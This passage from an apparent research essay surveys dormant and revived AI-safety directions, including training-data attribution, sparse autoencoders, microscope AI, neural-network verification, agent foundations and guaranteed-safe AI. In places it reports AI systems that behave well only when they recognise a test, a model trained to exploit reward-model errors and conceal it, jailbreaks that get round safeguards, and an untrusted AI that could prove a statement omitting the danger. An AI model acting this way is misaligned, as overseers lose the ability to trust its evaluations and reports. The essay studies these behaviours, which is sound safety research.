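L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The last term gives the direction in which the training example pushes the parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves, and its inverse converts that push into the resulting change in parameters. The first term converts that change into a change in the test loss.

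For example, suppose a model with a single parameter θ estimates a quantity from 100 measurements with an average of 3, and its loss on a measurement y is (θ − y)²/2. Training sets θ to 3, and H is 1. For a training measurement of 6 and a test value of 5, the gradients are −3 and −2, so the influence is −6. Removing that measurement should therefore raise the test loss by about 6/100, or 0.06. Refitting the model without it raises the loss by 0.061.

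The influence-function formula assumes that training has settled at the bottom of a simple bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of deep networks. Their Hessian is also enormous, since it has one entry for every pair of parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks, often wrong in a 50-layer one, and highly imprecise on the ImageNet photographs. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) described the reason as still unclear.

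The same year, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A full Hessian for the largest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats layers separately and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction these matrices define.

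Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential training texts had more abstract connections to the output in larger models than in smaller ones. Surprisingly, a training text's influence fell almost to zero if it mentioned two key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt.

The revival continued into October and November 2026, when *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) and *Under the Influence* (2026) addressed how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data and how to test the results. It is much less clear whether influence functions work. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to approximation errors, training that had not clearly converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily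 produce a matching change in its behaviour.

The direct way to check a claim about the training data is to alter the data and train again, which takes a lot of compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, this took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Without such checks, people can choose the answer they like. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever tracing method supports their claim.

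One obstacle, the amount of computation needed to handle the Hessian, explains much of the lull, and an observer in 2020 had a fair chance of foreseeing that it would be overcome. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) dates the eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC to 2018, two years before the paper on fragility, so someone who had identified the obstacle could have found a candidate solution already in print. EK-FAC made large-scale estimates practical, but it did not settle whether they were accurate enough to rely on, so predicting a revival would have been safer than predicting success.

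### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding represents each signal as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a dictionary learned from nature photographs contains small edge patterns like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Andrew Ng described a neural-network version, the sparse autoencoder, in 2011.

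The method became popular in interpretability more than a decade later because of a problem with neurons. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each as a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to find those directions:

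1. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero.
2. A decoder multiplies each number in z by its own learned direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x.
3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z. Suppose two activations often occur together at a strength of 2 each. If the dictionary has a separate direction for each, z has two entries of 2, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.4. A single diagonal direction gives the same reconstruction with one entry of 2.83 and a penalty of 0.28, so training favours the single direction. Researchers call these learned directions features and hope they match the concepts the model uses.

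In 2023, Bricken et al. at Anthropic and Cunningham et al. found features in small models for things like DNA sequences and legal language. By 2024, others had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified, and the model kept talking about the bridge. The wider field of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

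### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting prompts with harmful intent. Some of these prompts were disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The team trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They predicted that a classifier built from a few sparse-autoencoder features would work better on new jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

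The linear probe generalized better than the classifiers that used the autoencoder's features, with an AUC above 0.999 on the new data. A classifier using one feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but noticeably worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

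The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because before training it the team had used the autoencoder to find and remove clues in the data that might have misled the probe. For example, only the harmless prompts had contained questions. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well.

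Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone would not have made them change course, but other groups' disappointing results on probing models, steering them and removing knowledge from them also influenced the decision. They stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had overinvested in them, though they expected the tool to remain useful for exploring mysterious behaviour. They said they might return if researchers made significant progress on the core problems or if they saw an especially important and tractable direction. Few groups explain so clearly why they left a direction, and a forecaster can check whether the conditions for returning have been met.

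### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing a safety problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team thought it had learned little from its first months of work on sparse autoencoders because it had measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. Nobody knew what an improvement in those measures meant for practical use.

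Its leading example comes from Anthropic, which found no misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. But the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

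Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on this approach. Critics worry that these researchers are giving up the chance to understand models deeply. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that such an understanding could transform the problem of alignment, for example by guaranteeing that an AI system reports its beliefs honestly, while the pragmatic approach might only make existing strategies somewhat better.

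Much of the disagreement is about whether deep understanding can come from a series of smaller, useful steps. The Google DeepMind team wants work that produces useful results within about ten years, and it doubts long-term projects without clear milestones. A strict ten-year limit would have ruled out CIFAR's support for Hinton, but backpropagation's 1986 results would have satisfied a requirement for milestones.

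### Defenders and the results of 2026

*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the loss of interest an overcorrection. It concedes that the reconstructions capture only about 80% of the variation in activations, but notes that researchers tracing how a model reaches an answer can include the missing part as a separate item and see how much the answer depends on it. If the answer depends mostly on features, the missing 20% may not matter.

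Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be poor at acting on concepts researchers already know, but much better at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. This distinction explains much of the method's mixed record. In the harmful-intent test, the researchers knew what they wanted to detect, so they could label examples and train a probe directly, but they had not thought to look for question marks. Google DeepMind's retrospective draws much the same distinction, so critics and defenders differ mainly over how much effort the ability to reveal unexpected concepts justifies.

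Some of the newest evidence questions whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In a realistic version where some features were much more common than others, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although the reconstructions captured 71% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them.

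That success may be hard to repeat on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues had set TopK to 20 active features, which they knew was the correct average. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the setting rose from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the correct setting for a language model, or whether a single correct setting exists.

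Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with partly random ones on real language models. In one version, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored almost as well:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of interpretation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
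| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Heap and colleagues ran a test closer to the 2018 one in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and in many settings the scores resembled those from trained models. Both studies are stronger evidence against the usual scores than against sparse autoencoders. The restricted version was not purely random, because a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can still learn. But anyone who funded the method because those scores were rising had weaker evidence than it seemed.

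*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly reversed an earlier negative result on steering. With better feature labels, sparse autoencoders steered a model almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method, though still not as well as prompting. The procedure kept the 50 best matches between features and labels, so it mostly tested concepts that the autoencoder had captured well. Steering may work less well for a user who has a particular concept in mind. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison of methods for controlling a model's output language, in which steering with ordinary activations scored 84.5 and steering with sparse-autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

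The most impressive recent result does not use sparsity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward readable or true descriptions. The text stays readable because the describing model is first trained to write summaries and because training includes a KL penalty.

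Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version had sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The descriptions helped an AI agent find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour even without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Because the descriptions contain invented details, the researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other means.

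This counts as a revival of sparse autoencoders only if the direction is defined by its problem and reconstruction objective, since the dictionary and the sparsity penalty are gone. Sparse autoencoders in the narrower sense, with both of those parts, never became dormant. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new version in June. Neuronpedia (2026), a site that hosts interpretability tools, added 8.6 million neurons in November, along with a tool based on independent component analysis, an older way of splitting signals into parts. One release isn't enough to call a revival, but it shows people returning to the neurons that sparse autoencoders were supposed to replace.

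Attention fell after March 2025 mainly because researchers still could not check features against a known truth and because fashion had pushed expectations too high. Smith and colleagues' forecast from that low point has held up well, as sparse autoencoders are still useful for exploration but have not transformed the field. The move to descriptions in words was harder to predict, though several groups had already trained models to answer questions about activations. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently arrived at a very similar method at about the same time. An idea that separate groups reach independently at about the same time would probably have appeared without any particular grant.

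### Microscope AI

Microscope AI, in which people study a trained model instead of letting it act, depends on interpretability more than any of these uses. For instance, researchers might train a model to predict the results of chemistry experiments, then extract what it had learned and use that knowledge themselves. People would get much of the benefit of an advanced AI without the risk of it pursuing its own goals.

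The obstacle is that researchers would need to read knowledge out of a model accurately and in detail, including things no human knows yet. Google DeepMind's team says that anything close to a complete account of a model's workings still feels far out of reach. Neel Nanda, who formerly led the team's pursuit of this goal, now thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead, according to Wiblin. Natural language autoencoders are easier to read than lists of features, but they invent details, which is a serious problem here. An auditor can often check a description against the text the model was reading, but a chemist who reads about an unknown reaction would have to run the experiment to check it.

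The idea already works on a small scale. Smith and colleagues looked inside a model and discovered that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions. Peng and colleagues propose similar uses in the social and health sciences. These cases are easier because people can confirm the finding by looking at the data, and nobody needs to keep the model from being used.

Companies also have less reason to want microscope AI because they make money by deploying models. A participant in the 2026 forum discussion of abandoned ideas expected companies to turn to it if the next training run seemed dangerous and they did not know how to control the result. That could produce a revival, but as with phage therapy, greater need would not make the method work. Another participant saw the computer code and formal proofs that models write as a sign that microscope AI was still alive. People can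 check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, but they have to run the model to get one, which gives up microscope AI's main safety benefit.

Work on microscope AI therefore more likely stalled because of an obstacle than because someone refuted the idea. A forecaster could watch for researchers to read a previously unknown scientific fact from a model's activations, without asking the model for it, and for an experiment to then confirm the fact. Until something like that happens, better tools for auditing models are only weak evidence that microscope AI is becoming practical.

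## Formal methods and agent theory after their quiet years

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving how a system will behave before anyone relies on it. They have always had researchers, but for decades they had little practical effect outside a few successes. Alastair Donaldson worked on them from 2003 to 2015, then mostly switched to fuzzing, which tests software with random inputs. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), he recalls a fellow student telling him that nobody would ever use formal methods. He has now returned to them on a large scale because AI models have become good at writing proofs.

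### The parts of a guarantee

A formal guarantee needs a specification of exactly what the system must do, a model of the system and its surroundings, and a proof that the specification holds in that model. A correct proof provides little assurance if the specification is wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

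A tiny neural network can show how the parts fit together. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The model is the formula plus the assumption that x stays in that range.

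The simplest way to look for a proof is to track the range of each unit. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the specification, because it ignores the fact that the two units are never positive together. Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

- If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
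- If x is at most 0, the first unit is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

So y never exceeds 1, and the specification holds. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.9, the input x = 1 would have been a counterexample.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The proof also depends on the assumption about the surroundings. If x comes from a sensor that breaks and sends a reading of 5, then y = 5, even though the proof contains no mistake.

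### Neural-network verification since 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of this splitting. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. It then fixes these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so it is still intractable in the worst case.

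Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex handled 45 networks with 300 hidden units each. These networks were prototypes for a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The researchers proved, for instance, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is within a certain distance and on a collision course.

This line of work has stayed active. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still builds on the original solver, and the field's yearly competition is growing. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition ranked 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The best tools now compute bounds on graphics processors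 and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose, much as in the example above. The collision-avoidance questions originally took from seconds to days each, and the competition now allows about two minutes for each.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved the specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are some of the networks in the competition:

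| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a 30-dimensional box gets the right label |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is suitable across a range of aircraft positions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing anything from one pixel to the whole image does not change the label |

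The 138 million in the last row is less impressive than it looks. The competition included only 18 questions about that network, and changing a single pixel leaves many hidden units on the same side of zero, so there are fewer cases to split. The transformers are more relevant, because language models use the same basic design. But their proposers made them shallow and narrow so that the tools would have a chance, and the transformers classify only about 60% of images correctly. The 94% success rate doesn't carry over to networks in general, since the participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track.

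Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. In one benchmark, a network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and for 66.0% of images the verifier could also prove that no such change would make the label wrong. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

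Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would stay the same under very small changes to the numbers that represent the input. At one size of change, the method verified 54% of samples with one safety margin and 40% with a larger one. The larger margin produced no false guarantees in 450 tests on two models, which is encouraging, but it was chosen by testing, so there is no proof that the guarantees always hold.

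Even that result covers only inputs very close to particular ones. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier cannot give a guarantee for all inputs if it can only run the model and look at its answers, because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier therefore has to exploit some structure in the model or restrict the inputs.

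Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, so a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check the program itself, and their success rate fell to single digits on whole networks. Networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at their limit. Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

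A forecaster in 2017 who expected verifiers to handle much larger networks would have been right, but most of the properties verifiers prove are still about how a network responds to small changes in its input. Nobody has written a formula for "does not deceive its user" that a verifier could apply to a language model's weights.

### Agent theory and MIRI

From 2013, MIRI, the institute where Jessica Taylor devised quantilisers, focused mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how a very capable system should reason and choose. Its researchers hoped that once people understood such systems in principle, they would know what to prove about a real one.

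Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to give every provable statement a probability of 1 at once, which no computer can do. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI modeled uncertainty about mathematics by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A contract on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and a slow theorem prover gradually settles more contracts. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

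For example, if no efficient method can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, a logical inductor will eventually assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one of them is 7, long before anyone computes that digit. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm for logical induction and proved many of its properties, but it is far too slow to use.

*Embedded Agency*, the 2019 work that also raised doubts about quantilisers, describes a wider set of problems with applying textbook models of agents to real AI systems. A textbook agent is like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can't be damaged by it. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on and much smaller than that world, and it may be able to change its own code or build a successor.

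Standard reasoning can go wrong when an agent decides by proving statements about its own program. Suppose the agent must take either $5 or $10. If it can prove that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I will get nothing", because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. It may therefore take the $5, which makes the proof correct. The difficulty is defining what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

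MIRI moved its main effort to engineering-heavy research in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this work had "largely failed", meaning that he and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In 2023 the institute put policy and public communication first, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and governments had become more willing to listen. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, recorded her disagreement, arguing that MIRI had the greater advantage in research.

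MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* said the institute would continue to support some technical research. A few months later, it closed the agent foundations team. Abram Demski, a former member, wrote in *Leaving MIRI Seeking Funding* that the decision process had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year. He then spent more time applying for grants and jobs. According to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, several former members sought money through a new network called AFFINE but received relatively little, and the work still had no institution to host it.

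Judging by publication counts, agent foundations research is small but not dormant. The 2025 edition of the yearly field review listed ten outputs under agent foundations, and others under neighbouring headings such as natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds come to share concepts.

MIRI's withdrawal is weak evidence against the theory. The institute concluded that almost no technical approach would be ready in time, which counts against agent foundations about as much as against its rivals. It did not report a flaw in logical induction or a solution to the problems of embedded agency. Several researchers left because MIRI closed the team, so their departures are not separate evidence against the theory. The lack of practical results after more than a decade is stronger evidence. It suggests the theory is hard to connect to real systems, and anyone who wants to revive it should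 have a plan for making that connection.

### The renewed case for guarantees

In May 2024, a few months after MIRI announced its new priorities, 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a proposal for using formal guarantees on powerful AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
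- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be absolute, a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier uses more computing power. But the definition requires the world model to cover all the system's potential future effects that matter to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible.

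Their main argument is that testing can't give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Even simple cases take more testing than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about three million miles, and the result would apply only if driving conditions stayed the same.

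They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers with better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but the loads on a bridge are much easier to model than an AI system's effects on people.

David Dalrymple took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious technical projects. His Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only through verified channels. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered a single £18 million grant to a new organisation that would develop the machine learning for this.

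ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He already thought he would most likely reject every applicant.

Nora Ammann has since become programme director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan for the programme from May 2026, says the £18 million now goes to software tools that help people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. It also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

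ARIA's change of plan is a rare public example of a funder distinguishing whether a direction will succeed from whether its own money will help. Dalrymple became more confident that AI would be able to write the proofs, so he stopped funding that capability and moved the money to work he thought companies were less likely to do. The change also narrowed the original goal, because a verified firewall protects people from some misuse of AI but guarantees very little about what an advanced AI system will do once people let it act.

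### Whether anyone can specify and model the world

The main objection to guaranteed safety is that the real world is too complicated and changeable for a proof to cover. Donaldson quotes a 1979 version of this objection by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued that real programs consist largely of patches and improvised fixes, and that people keep changing them. They saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original.

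For AI, the first difficulty is writing the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that a system must never take an action that may plausibly cause someone harm. Stating this rule mathematically requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and they concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. The sentence classifier in the verification competition has the same problem on a small scale. Its designers wanted to guarantee that a chatbot recognises when someone asks whether it is human. They generated paraphrases of each question, turned them into lists of numbers and drew a box around them. A tool can prove that the classifier handles every point in the box correctly, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

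The world model is at least as hard. A proof limits the probability of harm only if the model is right, so the overall limit is

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

where ε is the proved limit under the model and δ is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Suppose ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred. The overall limit is then about 1%, and a better proof that reduced ε to one in a billion would hardly change it.

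Supporters reply that the model can be cautious instead of exact. Suppose a warehouse robot needs one second to cross an aisle and must stay at least a metre from people. If the model assumes that people move at no more than 2 metres per second, the robot must wait until nobody is within 3 metres of its path. If the model allows for someone sprinting at 8 metres per second, the distance becomes 9 metres. The cautious model doesn't have to predict what anyone will do. But in a busy warehouse the robot may hardly ever move, and the owner may switch the safeguard off.

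Another reply is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare what happens with what the model allows, and backup controllers that can take over. In the warehouse, a monitor could stop the robot when something moves faster than the assumed limit. This works if the monitor detects the problem in time and stopping is safe. Monitoring would help much less against a system that can foresee and exploit gaps in the model, or one whose harmful effects appear only months later.

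The most convincing reply is to start with systems in simple surroundings. A firewall either blocks a packet of data or lets it through, and people can describe those actions exactly. The US defence research agency DARPA showed in an earlier programme that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Success in such settings is evidence that guarantees work for well-defined software, but only weak evidence that they will work for an AI system that advises a government or runs a company, because most of the work there would be modelling the surroundings.

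### What has happened to the cost of proof

Until recently, proving that software was correct took an extreme amount of work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of C code, and the main proofs that it meets its specification run to about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original effort at about 20 person-years. When the team later added one feature, checking the system again took about another person-year. Donaldson also cites evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a specification twice as long would need about four times as much proof.

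AI has quickly changed formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version in the language of the proof checker Lean followed a day later. OpenAI published both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November its disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes, also passed Lean, as Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026). A checker such as Lean is a fairly small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

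Proofs about software are usually less deep than proofs of famous conjectures, but they involve thousands of definitions particular to one project. To measure how well AI copes with this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on the individual steps of seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data. It proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4, although on a different selection of 340 theorems. The new model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security-related projects outside seL4.

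These figures probably understate what AI can do now, because the model was tiny by current standards. They also cover only part of the job, since people had already stated each theorem correctly and the researchers gave the model the relevant definitions and previously proved results. On a new system, someone would first have to work out which theorems to prove, and a model that could prove half of them would save less than half the work if the remaining theorems were the harder ones.

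Donaldson's experience suggests that stronger models help with more than individual steps. He says the best models of late 2025 were a step change. With their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. He now works on Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build formally verified software for running language models. His account shows that a newcomer no longer needs years of training to begin, though one case can't establish how often newcomers succeed.

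AI has also made verification tools easier to build. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, which researchers had developed over many years. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but nobody has proved that the tool itself is correct.

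When AI produces designs faster, checking them can become the slowest step. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested reasoning models on writing hardware designs that meet a formal specification. The models outperformed the specialised tools for this task, but the checking program ran out of time on a significant fraction of their designs. The paper also tested models on translating ordinary descriptions into formal specifications, and found that one description can have several valid translations. Choosing between them requires someone who knows what the user wanted. Ammann's plan makes the similar point that as AI takes over the proofs, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions.

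### Which older directions benefit

Verified software benefits most from AI-written proofs, because the labor of proof was the main thing holding it back. People had identified this obstacle long before AI could remove it, just as they had known that neural networks needed faster chips. AI-written proofs also address much of the 1979 objection about changing programs, provided that AI can repair a proof each time someone edits the code. A forecaster could track how long such repairs take. If a change that once required a person-year from seL4's team could be done in a day, formal verification would become practical for software that companies update every week. For alignment, the most useful products would be secure containers for AI agents and systems that protect model weights from theft.

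The benefit to neural-network verification depends on the size of the network and the kind of property. AI can write better verifiers, but it can't make an NP-complete problem easy in the worst case. For small networks that control machines, a promising way around this is to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. Suppose a controller halves the distance x from its target at every step. The function V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, and since it can't go below zero, the system must approach its target. For a more complicated controller, an AI can search for a suitable V while a separate program checks that it always falls. One of the competition's benchmarks applies this approach to a simplified flying drone, with a network of only 275 parameters. Nobody knows of a comparable certificate for honesty in a large language model.

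The proofs that Guaranteed Safe AI needs may now be easy to produce, but in its full form the approach gains less from this than its supporters might hope, because the specification and the world model were always the more doubtful parts. AI can help draft both, but if the same untrusted AI writes the system, the specification and the proof, it could produce a valid proof of a statement that leaves out the danger. Grants for people and tools that find such omissions are therefore likely to make more difference than grants for theorem proving, which AI companies are already improving for their own reasons.

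The main obstacle in agent theory is finding the right definitions. Models that can write proofs still help, because a small group can now propose a definition, have a model derive its consequences, and discard it within days if one of them is absurd. In the $5 and $10 problem, for example, the group could test many proposed accounts of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. This makes a revival more likely than it was in 2024, and it suits the independent researchers who now do the work. However, a definition that survives these tests may still not describe a trained neural network.

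Some theoretical directions would gain almost nothing from a machine that could quickly extend their theory. TurnTrout's theorems about power-seeking are already correct, but he doubts that they apply to trained systems. Quantilisers already have a proved limit on harm, but they need a trusted base distribution.

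## Models for dividing money between active and dormant directions

A funder who thinks agent theory has better prospects than it had in 2024 still has to decide how much money, if any, to move to it from busier directions. Philosophers and mathematicians have modeled this kind of choice. Their models are too simple to set a budget, but they show which facts the decision depends on.

### Diminishing returns

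Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that in 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51% to 49%, until an experiment reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on whichever theory was ahead, the whole field would change sides because of a tiny difference. Each chemist would be acting sensibly, but nobody would be working on the other theory, even though it was almost as likely to be right.

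Kitcher then models a simpler choice, between two ways of working out the structure of a molecule. One uses X-ray images. The other relies on guesswork and building models, and everyone agrees that it is less promising. In one version, a method with n people working on it has a chance of success of

p·(1 − e^(−kn))

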